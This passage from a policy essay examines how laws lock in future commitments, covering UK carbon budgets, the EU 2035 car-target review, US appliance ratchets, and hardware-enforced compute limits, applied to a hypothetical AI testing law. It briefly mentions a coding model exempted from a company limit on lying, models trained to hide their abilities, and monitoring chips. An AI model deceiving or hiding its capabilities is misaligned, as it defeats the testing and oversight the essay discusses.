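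The arrangement gives companies fewer chances to influence the limit. They would have to persuade a committee of experts that publishes its reasoning, or persuade a minister to overrule the committee in public. Few companies can predict how an emissions limit in 2038 will affect them, so they also have less reason to lobby over it.

They can still try to weaken the policies that are supposed to keep emissions within the budget, while leaving the distant target unchanged. Environmental groups won High Court cases against two delivery plans from Conservative governments. In November 2026 the Climate Change Committee's *Carbon budgets, targets and progress* page carried a warning to the government about weakening the rule that makes carmakers sell more electric vehicles.

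The early budgets were also relatively easy to meet. Most of the reductions came from power stations, as the country stopped burning coal, and few households had to change anything. Later budgets depend on replacing boilers and cars.

Political support has also weakened. The House of Commons passed the original Act by 463 votes to 5, but the Conservatives and Reform UK both opposed the seventh budget, according to Holder's *'A decisive moment'*. Both parties have promised to abandon the 2050 target on which the budget is based. Britain will hold at least two general elections before 2038, and a new majority could repeal the Act.

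An AI law could copy the duty to publish independent advice and explain any departure from it. Copying the long lead time would be harder because safety tests for AI go out of date quickly.

### The review of Europe's car target

Legislators often include a review in a timetable so that they can correct mistakes. The EU did this in 2023 when it required new cars to emit no carbon dioxide from 2035. The regulation also required the Commission to review the law in 2026 and assess whether the targets should be reconsidered, but it set no criteria for deciding this.

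| Date | What happened to the targets for new cars | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | EU law required a 37.5% cut in average emissions by 2030 | 2023 |
| July 2021 | Commission proposed cuts of 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2035, which became law in 2023 | 2023 |
| December 2025 | Commission proposed lowering the 2035 cut to 90% | 2026 |
| November 2026 | Parliament's environment committee voted for 87.5% | Under way |
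| December 2026 | Governments were close to agreeing on 90% | Under way |

The EU has therefore both tightened and loosened its car targets. ICCT (2023), a clean transport research group, describes the earlier revision, which made the 2030 target much stricter. The Commission proposed it about two years before the review scheduled in *Regulation (EU) 2019/631 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019).

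The proposal to weaken the target also came early. T&E (2026), a clean transport campaign group, says the Commission moved it from the second quarter of 2026 to December 2025 after pressure from carmakers, leaving less time to consult people and assess the effects. Parliament had already voted by 458 to 101 in May 2025 to let manufacturers average their 2025 results over three years, according to the European Parliament's *CO2 emissions*.

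The review clause probably mattered less than who held power, since neither revision waited for its scheduled date and the Commission can propose an amendment at any time. But the clause legally required a review of the target, so nobody had to justify reopening it. Magenta (2026) reports that Massimiliano Salini, Parliament's lead negotiator, called the revision a "historic opportunity" to correct the EU's course.

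The vote in November 2026 followed heavy pressure from carmakers and national governments, according to Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026). The committee approved its position by 48 votes to 30. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* says the full Parliament is expected to vote in December.

On 5 December, Ireland, which chairs the governments' negotiations, offered a compromise. It would combine the 90 percent cut with extra credit for electric cars made in Europe, and let 4 percent of a carmaker's vehicles run only on renewable fuels. Ambassadors will discuss it on 9 December, according to Business Standard's *EU countries move closer to deal on new emissions rules for cars*.

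The Commission's version would allow a carmaker's new cars to emit an average of 11 grams per kilometre, offset by credits for cleaner steel and fuels. ICCT (2025) points out that it sets no later date for reaching zero. T&E expects battery-electric cars to make up about 85 percent of sales in 2035 under this version instead of 100 percent, although the share could range from 50 to 95 percent. T&E estimates that the change would add 720 million tonnes of emissions by 2050, an increase of 10 percent.

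The 100 percent target still applies if the negotiators fail to agree. That default helps supporters of the target only if they can block a new law, and both the governments and Parliament's committee now want a lower figure.

Legislators could have narrowed the scope of the review. For example, an AI law might allow a review to postpone a testing requirement only if the regulator finds that no developer can meet it. Companies would still dispute that finding, but a shift in political opinion would not be enough to reopen the requirement.

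### Standards that may not fall

ARI's plan for AI includes a ratchet, and American law has had one for household appliances since 1987. The Department of Energy may raise an efficiency standard but not weaken it.

In January 2001, in the last days of the Clinton administration, the department required new central air conditioners to be 30 percent more efficient. The Bush administration tried to reduce the increase to 20 percent before it took effect, and environmental groups and several states sued. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the ratchet prohibited the reduction, and the stricter standard began in 2006.

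In 2020 the department got round it by creating a separate class, with no efficiency standard, for dishwashers that finish a normal cycle within an hour. AI products would be easy to reclassify in the same way. xAI did this when it exempted a coding model from the company's own limit on lying.

A ratchet can also discourage a regulator from raising standards in the first place. Suppose a regulator is considering a new safety test for AI models. The test would bring society a gain of 10 a year if it works and a loss of 15 a year if it doesn't, and the regulator would know which after one year. If the two outcomes are equally likely and a ratchet keeps the test in place for ten years, the expected result is

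0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25,

so the regulator should not introduce the test. If it could drop a failed test after a year, the expected result would be 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 15 = 42.5, and the test would be well worth trying.

The ratchet becomes more attractive if the regulator is 90 percent sure that the test works. Its expected result is then 75. Without the ratchet, companies might persuade the regulator to drop a useful test after one year. If the probability of this is c, the expected result is

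0.9 × (100 − 90c) − 0.1 × 15 = 88.5 − 81c.

The ratchet is better if c is more than one in six, so it suits duties that regulators already understand, such as reporting serious incidents, better than experimental tests of what a model can do. But companies may fight each increase harder if they know the regulator can't reverse it later.

### The power to repeal

None of these devices normally prevents a legislature from repealing its own law. The British Parliament cannot bind its successors, and one Congress generally cannot stop the next from changing an ordinary statute. A clause that forbids repeal does not help, because the later legislature can repeal that clause too.

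The appliance ratchet, for example, binds the Department of Energy but not Congress. In December 2024 the department issued a stricter standard for tankless gas water heaters. Congress and President Trump cancelled it less than five months later, under a law that lets Congress overturn recent regulations by a simple majority.

These devices can make a reversal slower or more visible, or require more people to agree to it. Nobody has measured whether any of them comes close to making reversal 8 to 24 times harder, the range needed in the lobbying model described earlier.

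Stronger protection has to come from outside ordinary legislation. A constitution can provide it, and so can a treaty if other countries are willing to retaliate for a breach. In California, a law that voters pass directly can also provide it, because the legislature cannot change such a law unless the law allows it. In 2020 voters approved a privacy law that legislators may amend by a simple majority only if the change is consistent with the law's purpose and advances it, so they can strengthen the law but not weaken it.

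Californians could in principle pass an AI testing timetable with the same protection. Congress could still override it. AI companies could also fund a campaign to put their own timetable on the ballot, and if voters approved a lenient one, legislators would find it just as hard to tighten.

### Chips that enforce a rule

Some researchers propose building commitments into the hardware that AI developers use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. The second processor could stop a training run from exceeding a computing limit, or require a safety test before the run continues. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

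States could use such chips to commit, for a limited time, not to train more capable models. The chip's owner might control the rules alone, or several states might have to approve any change. Suppose the United States, the EU and Japan fix a limit until 2030 and agree that all three must approve any earlier change. If Congress repealed the underlying American law in 2028, the chips would still enforce the limit.

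That is a stronger commitment than any statute could provide, but only for chips that contain the device. A developer could use older or foreign chips instead. Petrie and colleagues expect the method to cover only the most advanced AI, and early versions may have to compromise on security. They also acknowledge that testing a model trained to hide its abilities remains very difficult.

The chips would stop working without regular software updates, perhaps every three months. Anyone who could withhold an update could shut down a data centre. If the three governments quarrelled, they might stop the chips without meaning to. A mistaken rule would also be as hard to remove as a good one.

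### A three-step testing law

To compare these devices, suppose a legislature passes a law in 2027 that covers developers of the most capable AI models. From January 2028, developers must test whether each model could help someone attack a computer network, and report the results. From January 2030, an outside evaluator must repeat the tests before a model's release. From January 2032, a developer may release a model only if the evaluator finds that the risk is below a set level. The regulator must publish the detailed rules a year before each step.

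The table shows what would probably happen if the legislature added one device to this timetable.

| Device | The regulator is late | Companies are unready | The risk is smaller than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The step begins without detailed rules, and companies ask for a delay | Legislators must enforce the step or postpone it | The step applies until legislators change it |
| Hammer: no new releases until the rules exist | Companies press the regulator to finish | The hammer does not help, because it punishes only a late regulator | The regulator can publish lenient rules on time |
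| Independent committee | The committee criticises the delay in public | It advises whether the companies could have prepared | It recommends a higher permitted level of risk |
| Review in 2029 | The review offers a chance to postpone the later steps | Companies may stay unready to influence the review | Legislators can relax the later steps before anyone pays for them |
| Ratchet | It protects only rules that the regulator has already issued | The regulator cannot weaken those rules | Only the legislature can relax them |
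| Chips that enforce the rules | They keep applying the old rules | They block training runs that break the rules | The limit stays until it expires or everyone with a say agrees to lift it |

The hammer in this example may be too strong. If a new model would bring its developer an extra $500 million a month, a six-month delay by the regulator would cost that developer $3 billion. Every large developer would ask the legislature to remove the hammer, and customers waiting for new models would support them. A milder default could require developers to pay for two outside evaluations at $5 million each until the rules appear. Developers would still want the regulator to finish the rules, but would have far less reason to fight for repeal.

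Legislators could also use different devices for different steps. The first step requires only testing and reporting, so a ratchet could protect it with little risk of locking in a serious mistake. The second step depends on the regulator approving evaluators and publishing methods, so the mild hammer suits it.

The third step is the most expensive and the hardest to define so far ahead. The law could have a committee review it in 2030 and let it go ahead unless legislators vote to change it. Suppose the step would cost the industry $200 million a year and the risk turns out to be small. If legislators acted on the committee's advice before 2032, companies would avoid most of that cost. If legislators started only when the step took effect and needed two years to repeal it, companies would have spent $400 million on an unnecessary rule.

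Companies could still be unprepared in 2032, and none of these devices would make it painless to enforce the step against all of them. The legislature could reduce the disruption by letting existing models stay on sale and blocking only new ones. Customers would then miss an improvement rather than lose a service they already relied on, so legislators would find it easier to keep the date.
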